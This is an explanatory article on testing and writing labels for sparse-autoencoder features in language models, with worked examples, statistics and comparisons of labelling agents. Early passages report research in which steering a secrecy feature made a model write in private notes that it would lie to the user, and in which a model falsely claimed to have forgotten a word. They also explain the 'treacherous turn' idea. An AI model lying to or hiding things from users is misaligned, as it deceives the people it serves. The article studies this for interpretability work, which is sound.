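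In some of the failures, the label was broader than the feature's effect. The "equipment" feature turned advice on eco-friendly holidays into advice about shoes, and the "training" feature filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. In other failures, the judge was probably wrong. The "ornithology" feature produced a biography of Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird", which GPT-4o, the judge, rated zero for the concept. A low steering score can therefore mean that the feature has no related effect, that its label is too broad, or that the judge missed the connection.

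### Anthropic's caution about safety features

Templeton and colleagues reported features for deception, power-seeking, biological weapons and other dangerous subjects, and warned readers not to infer much from their existence. They distinguished between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying in the real world". Text on the internet discusses lying, so it would be more surprising if a model trained on that text had no such features.

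A reader who saw only the label "treacherous turn" could easily think that the feature was mainly about AI systems, because in AI safety the term means that an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The feature's top texts instead concern a company that goes back on its word after a takeover, a website that adds advertisements once it dominates its market, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise after a confession. The feature might also fire on text about AI systems.

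Steering showed more about what the features do than the top texts could. When the team held a feature for secrecy at five times its maximum, the model wrote in its private notes that it would lie to the user and keep a secret. This shows that the feature can cause deceptive behaviour, but not that it ever does so in ordinary use, where it never reaches that strength. The team makes a similar point about a feature for hatred, which produced racist text at 20 times its maximum. They suggest that this may have forced the model to do something it had been trained to resist.

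Another experiment began with a falsehood that the model produced without any steering. Asked to forget a word, it replied that it had, although its design makes forgetting impossible. The team noticed that a feature for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before the answer. When they held that feature at twice its maximum, the model revealed the word and explained that it couldn't forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also corrected the falsehood. The experiment does not show that a lack of activity in either feature had caused the falsehood.

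When the team asked the model about itself, features connected with destructive AI, consciousness and ghosts were also active. They caution that this doesn't mean the model has malicious goals or is conscious. A model that answers as an AI assistant may draw on common stories about AI just because they are relevant to the question. They say that many of these features could plausibly be useful for safety, but that their work does not show that any of them are.

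### Labels as findings about text

Some researchers use features to study documents instead of the model. They don't have to show that a feature causes anything, but they must word its label more carefully because the label is their finding.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a system that suggests, for instance, what distinguishes headlines that attract clicks. It trains an SAE on one embedding per text and selects features that predict the outcome. GPT-4o then writes three candidate labels for each selected feature, each from ten strongly and ten weakly activating texts. GPT-4o mini marks which of 100 strongly and 100 weakly activating texts fit each label, and the system keeps the label with the highest F1 score.

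The team also worked out how far a label can depart from its feature. Let S be the difference in the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, between texts where something is present and texts where it is absent. Then

|S(label) − S(feature)| ≤ (1 − m) / q

where m is the smaller of the label's specificity and sensitivity. The term q is the share of texts without the feature or the share that don't fit the label, whichever is smaller. Suppose that a feature has S = 0.30, and that its label has a specificity of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.8 and q = 0.94. The right-hand side is about 0.21, so the label must have a difference of at least 0.09 in the same direction as the feature's. With the label from the previous section that had a balanced accuracy of 0.84 but a sensitivity of 1.9%, the right-hand side is about 1.3. Since S can't exceed 1, the formula then guarantees nothing, however well the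 feature itself predicts the outcome.

The team tested the labels without relying on this guarantee. GPT-4o mini read texts that weren't used in the search and marked whether each one fitted the label, and the team tested whether these marks predicted the outcome. They did for 45 of 60 labels from three datasets, after a correction for multiple tests. For example, headlines that mentioned surprise or shock tended to get more clicks, and headlines that asked the reader a question tended to get fewer. Because this test doesn't use the feature, the finding about headlines would hold even if a label described its feature badly.

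On a set of Wikipedia articles with known categories, two of five labels matched their categories exactly. One label was too narrow, naming highways in New York State when the category covered roads across the north-eastern United States. Another was too broad, covering historical battles in general when the category included only those since 1800.

*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares collections of text using an SAE with 65,536 features, trained on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers ran documents through the model and recorded each feature's maximum activation. To find out how one chatbot's answers differed from those of its rivals, they relabelled the 200 features whose frequencies differed most. A language model summarised the new labels as at most ten hypotheses, and another checked every answer to measure how often each hypothesis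 was true. The reported frequencies come from this check, not from the features. Grok-4, for example, clarified ambiguous questions more often than nine other models.

Such checks test a label's wording, so they can't stop someone from reading a broad label too narrowly. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 30 of 1,000 answers from one chatbot and 80 of 1,000 from another, and the extra 50 are crime stories that users asked for. A judge asked whether the answers involve deception will confirm the difference. A report that then calls the second chatbot more deceptive will be wrong, even though the judge checked every answer. The judge should have checked whether the answers were meant to mislead the user, because that is what the report claims.

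The same label can describe documents that discuss a behaviour and documents that exhibit it. When Jiang and colleagues searched for "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding search returned a document about such loops, while the SAE search returned a document that repeated itself. The only way to tell which kind a feature finds is to read the documents.

### When a rough label is enough

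Researchers who use labels to decide what to read next can reasonably ignore much of this. Templeton and colleagues compare automatic labels to variable names in a program, which help a reader find the right place without describing everything that happens there. They usually found features by running a few relevant prompts and reading the labels of the most active features, and then examined the promising ones in detail. If they examined a useless feature because its label was wrong, they lost a few minutes.

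Jiang and colleagues used labels as a clue when they studied the training data of Tulu-3, an open language model, but they based their conclusion on the text itself and on new prompts. In 10,000 examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses. The label "hope" didn't explain the link to mathematics, so they read the examples and found that many solutions ended with "I hope it is correct". They then wrote new prompts and found that Tulu-3 had learned to add the phrase, especially to problems that had several parts and involved a character, and sometimes even to programming questions.

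Skipping the checks also saves money. Movva and colleagues spent $1.29 processing a collection of congressional speeches with the step that chooses among three labels, and $0.15 without it. Skipping that step is reasonable if someone will test the resulting hypotheses anyway.

An invented example shows where this defence fails. An auditor has 100,000 chatbot answers, 100 of which contain a lie. A "deception" feature fires on 80 of the lies and on 1,920 harmless answers. The label is wrong for 96% of these 2,000 answers, but if she reads them all, she will find 80 lies, about 40 times as many as in a random sample of the same size.

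If she reported, without reading the answers, that 2% of them were deceptive, she would exaggerate the problem twentyfold. She also could not say she had found every lie, since 20 of them are among the other 98,000 answers. Reading 500 of those at random would probably not help, because she would have about a 90% chance of finding no lies.

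## How to tell the readings apart: a worked example

The researcher's three papers, on drug doses, water in pipes and vitamin intake, fit all four readings, so rereading them won't help her choose. She needs new evidence that would differ depending on which reading is right. The table shows what each reading predicts.

| Test | One shared property | Several meanings | No coherent meaning | Skewed top documents |
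|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts from new fields | One description predicts which texts fire | A short list of descriptions does clearly better than any single one | Nothing does much better than guessing | A label from the top documents fails, but one from a wider sample may work |
| Changing one detail at a time | The same kind of change stops the firing in every field | Different changes stop it in different fields | No kind of change has a consistent effect | Strong and weak examples react differently |
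| A new corpus | New subjects, same property | The same groups in new proportions | Another mixture | A different pattern at the top |
| A new training seed | A matching feature usually appears | A match appears, or a separate feature for each meaning | Often no match | No prediction |

The last column is about the researcher's list, not the feature itself, so she should read a wider sample before deciding how many meanings her feature has.

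Checking whether a feature recurs with a different training seed is the weakest of these tests. Some features that are easy to label appear in only one training run. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of 138 studies, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, that recurrence alone does not show that a feature's description is right.

### The tokens that fire

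The researcher starts by finding the token with the highest activation in each paper. All the texts and numbers in her tests are invented.

| Paper | Passage | Peak token | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial | "Side effects were rare up to 40 mg but common above that dose" | above | 9.4 |
| Pipe flow | "The flow turned turbulent once its speed exceeded 0.3 m/s" | exceeded | 9.1 |
| Vitamin study | "Extra vitamin D strengthened bones, but past 20 µg it made no difference" | past | 8.8 |

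All three passages describe an effect that changes beyond a threshold, but they also have more superficial similarities. Each contains a number with a unit and a word for exceeding, and each comes from an abstract with the heading "Results".

She can test most of these by editing the text. Deleting the heading from the drug trial lowers the peak from 9.4 to 9.3, and replacing "40 mg" with "a moderate dose" lowers it to 8.7, so neither explains much. A token's activation depends only on that token and the text before it, so her edits have to come before the peak. In the pipe-flow paper the unit comes after the peak and can't have caused it.

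To test the words for exceeding, she puts them into texts that have no threshold. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used this method on features that fire more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens into text with no reasoning in it. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features. They tried several ways of inserting the tokens and counted the one with the largest effect, which raises the figures somewhat. The remaining features failed a second test, in which a language model found texts without reasoning that activated them and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not.

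The researcher's feature does better. It reaches only 0.4 on "The picture hangs above the sofa" and zero on "We walked past the bank".

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, check single words more thoroughly by putting each of a model's roughly 256,000 tokens into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token. One feature's 45 examples on Neuronpedia were mostly about the English word "the", but the scan showed that the feature also fired on Italian words such as "nella" and "nei", which mean "in the". A scan that finds nothing is less informative. For example, another feature fired on no token by itself but fired on 39 tokens, including "soundness" and "flawless", when they followed the word "Despite".

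Tokens can be coherent when their contexts are not, and vice versa, so the labelling procedure in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rates the coherence of each separately, on a scale of 1 to 5.

### Rival labels from the whole range

Before reading further, the researcher sets aside every text about law or sport, so that two fields play no part in her choice of label. She divides the feature's activation range, from 0 to 10, into five equal intervals and draws 40 texts from each. She reads half and keeps the rest for testing.

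The texts in the middle of the range are not scientific papers. One describes a bank account with a fee for balances under £500, and another a road that closes when the river reaches a certain height. She writes down five rival labels:

- scientific research
- how an outcome changes with a measured quantity
- an effect that changes beyond a threshold
- words for exceeding, such as "above"
- drug doses, vitamins or water in pipes

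More texts like her original three would fit nearly all of these labels, so she looks for texts that fit only some of them. The table shows whether each label predicts that the feature will fire.

| New text | Research | Measured quantity | Threshold | Exceeding words | List of topics | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A paper describing a new beetle | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| A paper in which crop yield rises steadily with fertiliser | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | 0.6 |
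| "Sales exceeded expectations" | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1.1 |
| "Take one 20 mg tablet a day" | No | No | No | No | Yes | 0 |
| "The syrup stays clear until 160 °C, then turns brown" | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | 7.2 |

Only the threshold label is correct for every row. The crop paper is the most useful of the five because it is evidence against her first guess, "how an outcome changes with a measured quantity", but not against the narrower threshold label.

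She then checks the threshold label against the 100 texts she has not yet read, 20 from each of five activation intervals. The label fits 20, 18 and 16 texts in the top three intervals, but only 9 and 3 in the bottom two. She therefore limits her claim to activations above 4 and, from then on, counts the feature as firing only above that level.

She also ranks the texts in a second corpus, of news stories and forum posts. The top texts are about baggage fees, phone data limits and fevers in children. These subjects are completely different from those in the first corpus, but nearly all the texts contain a threshold. Finally, she retrains the SAE with four new seeds. Three of the new SAEs have a feature that points in nearly the same direction as the original feature and fires on most of the same texts.

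### Minimal pairs from law and sport

A minimal pair is two texts that differ in one property and in as little else as possible. The researcher writes ten pairs about law and ten about sport before running any of them through the model. One of the law pairs is:

- With a threshold: "Firms with fewer than 50 staff may skip the report, but larger ones must file it."
- Without: "Firms in farming may skip the report, but those in retail must file it."

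And one of the sport pairs is:

- With a threshold: "Runners who need more than six hours get no medal, but faster ones do."
- Without: "Runners who cut a corner get no medal, but the others do."

The feature fires on 17 of the 20 texts with a threshold and 2 of the 20 without. Among the texts with a threshold, it fires at about the same rate in both fields, on 9 of 10 in law and 8 of 10 in sport. Because the texts come in pairs, she can also compare the two versions in each pair and count the results.

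| | Version without fires | Version without is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version with a threshold fires | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Version with a threshold is silent | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 18 | 20 |

In 17 pairs, only one of the two versions fires. If the threshold made no difference, it would be equally likely to be either one, and the probability of at least 16 out of 17 going the way she predicted would be

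(17 + 1) / 2¹⁷ ≈ 0.00014

This is about one in 7,300. She chose the label before writing the pairs, so the result can't be due to a vague phrase easily fitting a few documents by chance.

The percentages are less certain. With 20 texts of each kind, the true rate could plausibly be from 64% to 95% for texts with a threshold and from 3% to 30% for texts without one. These ranges hold only if her sentences are typical of law and sport, which is doubtful because one person wrote all of them. It would be better if someone who hadn't seen the activations wrote half.

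### Hard negatives

Lamsiyah and colleagues call a label weak if it rests only on selected activating examples. They call it moderately supported if it predicts activation on unseen texts, including ones that should not activate the feature, and the researcher's label has reached this level. Stronger support requires hard negatives and counterexamples that separate the label from similar labels.

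Her pairs are flawed because the versions with a threshold contain numbers and comparisons, such as "fewer than 50" and "larger", and the other versions do not. The feature might be responding to those rather than to the threshold, so she also writes 20 hard negatives of each of four kinds.

| Kind of text | Example | Fires on |
|---|---|---|
| A number and a comparison, with no change in the effect | "Firms with 50 staff filed the report, and larger ones did too" | 1 of 20 |
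| A steady change | "Every extra lap costs the runner another two minutes" | 2 of 20 |
| A word for exceeding, with no effect | "The crowd was well above the usual size" | 1 of 20 |
| A change at a date | "Entry was free until 2015, but visitors have paid since" | 11 of 20 |

Numbers and comparisons alone don't activate the feature, but changes at a date often do. She could broaden the label to "something that changes once a limit is passed, whether an amount or a date", but these 20 texts suggested that label, so she would need new texts to test it. She keeps the narrower label and records dates as a known exception.

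Lamsiyah and colleagues say that controls must preserve whatever should stay the same according to the label's claim, so the right controls depend on the label. The threshold label is about meaning, so a rewording must keep the threshold, and the feature should still fire when she changes "exceeded 0.3 m/s" to "got faster than 0.3 m/s". If the label named the word "exceeded" instead, the feature would not have to fire on the reworded text.

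Writing hard negatives by hand is slow, and people tend to think of the same few kinds. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, instead use a similarity measure to find sentences that resemble activating ones but don't activate the feature. They report that labels from existing methods tend to be too broad, and that close negatives are more effective at showing this.

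### Steering

The tests so far concern what activates the feature. To find out what it does, the researcher raises its activation while the model continues 20 openings such as "Adding salt to a soup". She changes the model's vector x to

x′ = x + (f′ − f) d

where f is the feature's original activation, f′ is the new one and d is the feature's direction. If the activation was 2 and she wants 8, she adds 6d. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form of edit because it leaves the SAE's reconstruction error in place. If she replaced x with an edited reconstruction, she would also remove everything that the SAE had failed to capture, and couldn't tell which of the two changes had altered the output.

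She chooses a strength of 8 because the feature reaches it in ordinary text. Two readers who don't know which outputs are steered find a threshold in 13 of the 20 steered continuations, such as salt improving a soup only up to a point. They find one in 3 of the 20 ordinary continuations, and in 4 of 20 when she adds an equal amount of an unrelated feature's direction.

Even if steering had not produced that effect, the label would still be a good description of what activates the feature. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both the activating texts and the effect on the output. For 70.7% of them, the two descriptions differed in meaning. Most of these differing descriptions were still related. For example, one feature fires on tourism and promotes destination names such as Malibu and Puglia. But another fires on the word "progress" and promotes British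 forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". The exact percentage is uncertain, because two human judges who sorted 40 features into these categories agreed on only 70% of them.

### If the results had been different

Suppose the feature had fired on only 2 of the 20 threshold texts from law and sport, and on 1 of the 20 others. The threshold label would have failed, and she would go back to the fields where she knows the feature fires. She writes new texts about drugs, vitamins and pipes and changes one detail at a time. Removing the amount stops the feature from firing on 18 of 20 texts about drugs or vitamins, while removing the threshold makes no difference. In texts about pipes, it fires only if the water is moving. On a fresh set of texts, the labels "amounts of a drug or vitamin" and "moving water" together have a balanced accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.61 for the best single description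 she can find. She should report two meanings, rather than the three her documents would have suggested, because removing the amount has the same effect in texts about drugs and vitamins.

The edits might also have shown no pattern. Removing the amount might have stopped the feature firing in 5 of 20 texts, removing the threshold in 4, and changing the journal's name in 5. If her best list of descriptions also had a balanced accuracy of 0.54, texts from the middle of the range looked as mixed as those at the top, and none of the four retrained SAEs had a matching feature, she should leave the feature unlabelled.

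The hardest case is a result such as the feature firing on 11 of 20 texts with a threshold and 5 of 20 without. If it fires on only the threshold version in 8 pairs and only the other version in 2, the probability of getting at least 8 out of 10 by chance is about 5.5%. The label may be partly right, or she may have been lucky, so she should record the feature as undecided or write more pairs.

Writing more pairs has a catch. If she checks the probability after each new pair and stops as soon as it falls below 5%, she will accept useless labels far more than 5% of the time. One solution is to keep a running score that starts at 1. Each pair in which only the threshold version fires multiplies it by 1.6, and each pair in which only the other version fires multiplies it by 0.4. If the threshold makes no difference, the average multiplier is 1, and the score has at most a one-in-20 chance of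 ever reaching 20, however long she continues. Her 8 and 2 give

1.6⁸ × 0.4² ≈ 6.9

Three more pairs in the predicted direction would take her to about 28, which is enough to stop. Her actual results, 16 pairs in the predicted direction and 1 against, give about 738.

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera proposes using similar running scores for causal tests, in which a researcher removes a feature and measures the effect. The framework also limits the share of false discoveries when a researcher tests many features at once.

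### Agents that run the tests

All this is a lot of work for one feature, so several teams have handed it to agents, which are language models that choose their own next step and can run experiments. The best known for SAE features is SAGE, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, built with GPT-5 in every role:

1. Read the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly and write four rival explanations. At least one has to concern what should not activate the feature.
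2. Write a test text for each explanation, run it through the model and record the feature's activation.
3. Accept the explanation, reject it, refine it, or keep it and try a different text.
4. Repeat until every explanation has been accepted or rejected, or the turns run out. Combine the accepted ones into a final label, which can list several meanings.

One feature had the Neuronpedia label "English negative contractions using 'n't'". SAGE tried "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to "can't". Another feature was labelled as concerning locks in multithreaded code. SAGE confirmed that it fired on code in several languages and also tried the sentence "He turned the lock on the door". The feature did not fire on that sentence, and SAGE included this result in the final label.

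Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method on ten features from each of four layers in three models, using the same top texts and GPT-5 for both. For the generative accuracy test, a language model wrote new sentences from the label, and a sentence counted as a success if it reached half of the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 and Neuronpedia 0.30. Predictive accuracy was the correlation between predicted and real activations on held-out texts. SAGE's lead on this measure was much smaller, with an average of 0.71 to Neuronpedia's 0.64.

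The generative test contains no near misses, so it favours narrow labels. A label that names one word will score perfectly if that word always activates the feature, even if a hundred other words also activate it.

Liu and colleagues tested SAGE's labels on 100 features of Gemma-2-2B. Of the texts that fitted a label, 84.6% activated the feature, but only 72.8% of near misses correctly left it inactive. Their own agent, DAFI, scored 91.6% and 91.2% at a similar cost. However, the comparison favours DAFI, because it revises its labels for up to ten rounds to pass both tests, while SAGE has no explicit target for near misses.

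*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that tests each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls. It ranks the rival labels on seven measures, and if labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports the feature as polysemantic. One feature in the paper is a lot like the researcher's. Its rival labels included "Coding snippets and equations", medical research, and a combination of pharmacology and geometry. After four rounds of refinement none was clearly ahead, so the agent reported several meanings. But a ranking only compares labels with one another, so a near tie could also mean that they all fit equally badly. The main safeguard against this is a minimum score from a language model that judges how well each label fits.

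The headline result is weaker than it looks because each original label competed against four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined label would come first 80% of the time. A refined label came first for 64% of features when GPT-4o mini ran the agent, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore about what chance would produce, and with GPT-4o mini the original came first nearly twice as often as expected by chance. The individual cases, such as a vague label about technology that became one about informal French, are better evidence that refinement can help.

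Agents have a clear advantage over a scorer that only reads labels, because they measure the feature's actual activations. But the agent still chooses which texts to try and interprets the results. Kim and colleagues warn that the final judgment rests with a language model whose errors may go unnoticed. Making the agent state rival explanations before each experiment helps a little. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which explains parts of circuits instead of SAE features, has to list three to five each time.

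SAGE used about 800,000 tokens per feature in Liu and colleagues' comparison. At that rate, labelling all 24,576 features in the SAE that contains feature 5549 would take about 20 billion tokens. For now, agents make the most sense for features that someone has a particular reason to understand.

### Writing the result down

An explainer that saw only the original three papers might have returned "scientific research" without showing how it reached that label, and the beetle paper is evidence against it. A careful label includes a short phrase for people who are searching or skimming and, for anyone who wants to rely on it, a record of how it was reached.

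| Part of the record | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Label | An effect or rule that changes once an amount passes a limit |
| Corpus | Journal abstracts and web pages, then news stories and forum posts |
| Range tested | All activations. The label holds above 4, and most texts below 4 do not fit it |
| Score | 20 new minimal pairs from law and sport: fires on 17 with a threshold and 2 without |
| Known exceptions | Fires on 11 of 20 texts in which something changes at a date |
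| Retraining | Matching feature in 3 of 4 new SAEs |
| Effect | At activation 8, thresholds appear in 13 of 20 continuations, against 3 of 20 normally |

The raw counts are more useful than a single score because a reader can see how small the test was. The score also needs a description of the texts that should not activate the feature, because harder texts lower the score. Even a complete record leaves open whether training the SAE made the feature interpretable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines remained competitive with a fully trained SAE on four standard measures.

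Exceptions can sometimes go in the label itself. SAGE labelled one feature as the word "amnesty" and added that it does not fire on "Amnesty International", which prevents the most likely mistake. Long lists of exceptions would make a label hard to use, so they belong in the record.

If the tests had found nothing, the entry should say "no label" and give the evidence in the same way: "No label. The best of 12 descriptions had a balanced accuracy of 0.54 on 80 new texts from the whole activation range. No match in four retrained SAEs." An undecided feature needs a different entry, such as "Undecided. Possibly thresholds: fires on 11 of 20 texts with a threshold and 5 of 20 without." Anyone who later has more time or a better idea will then know which features are worth another look.
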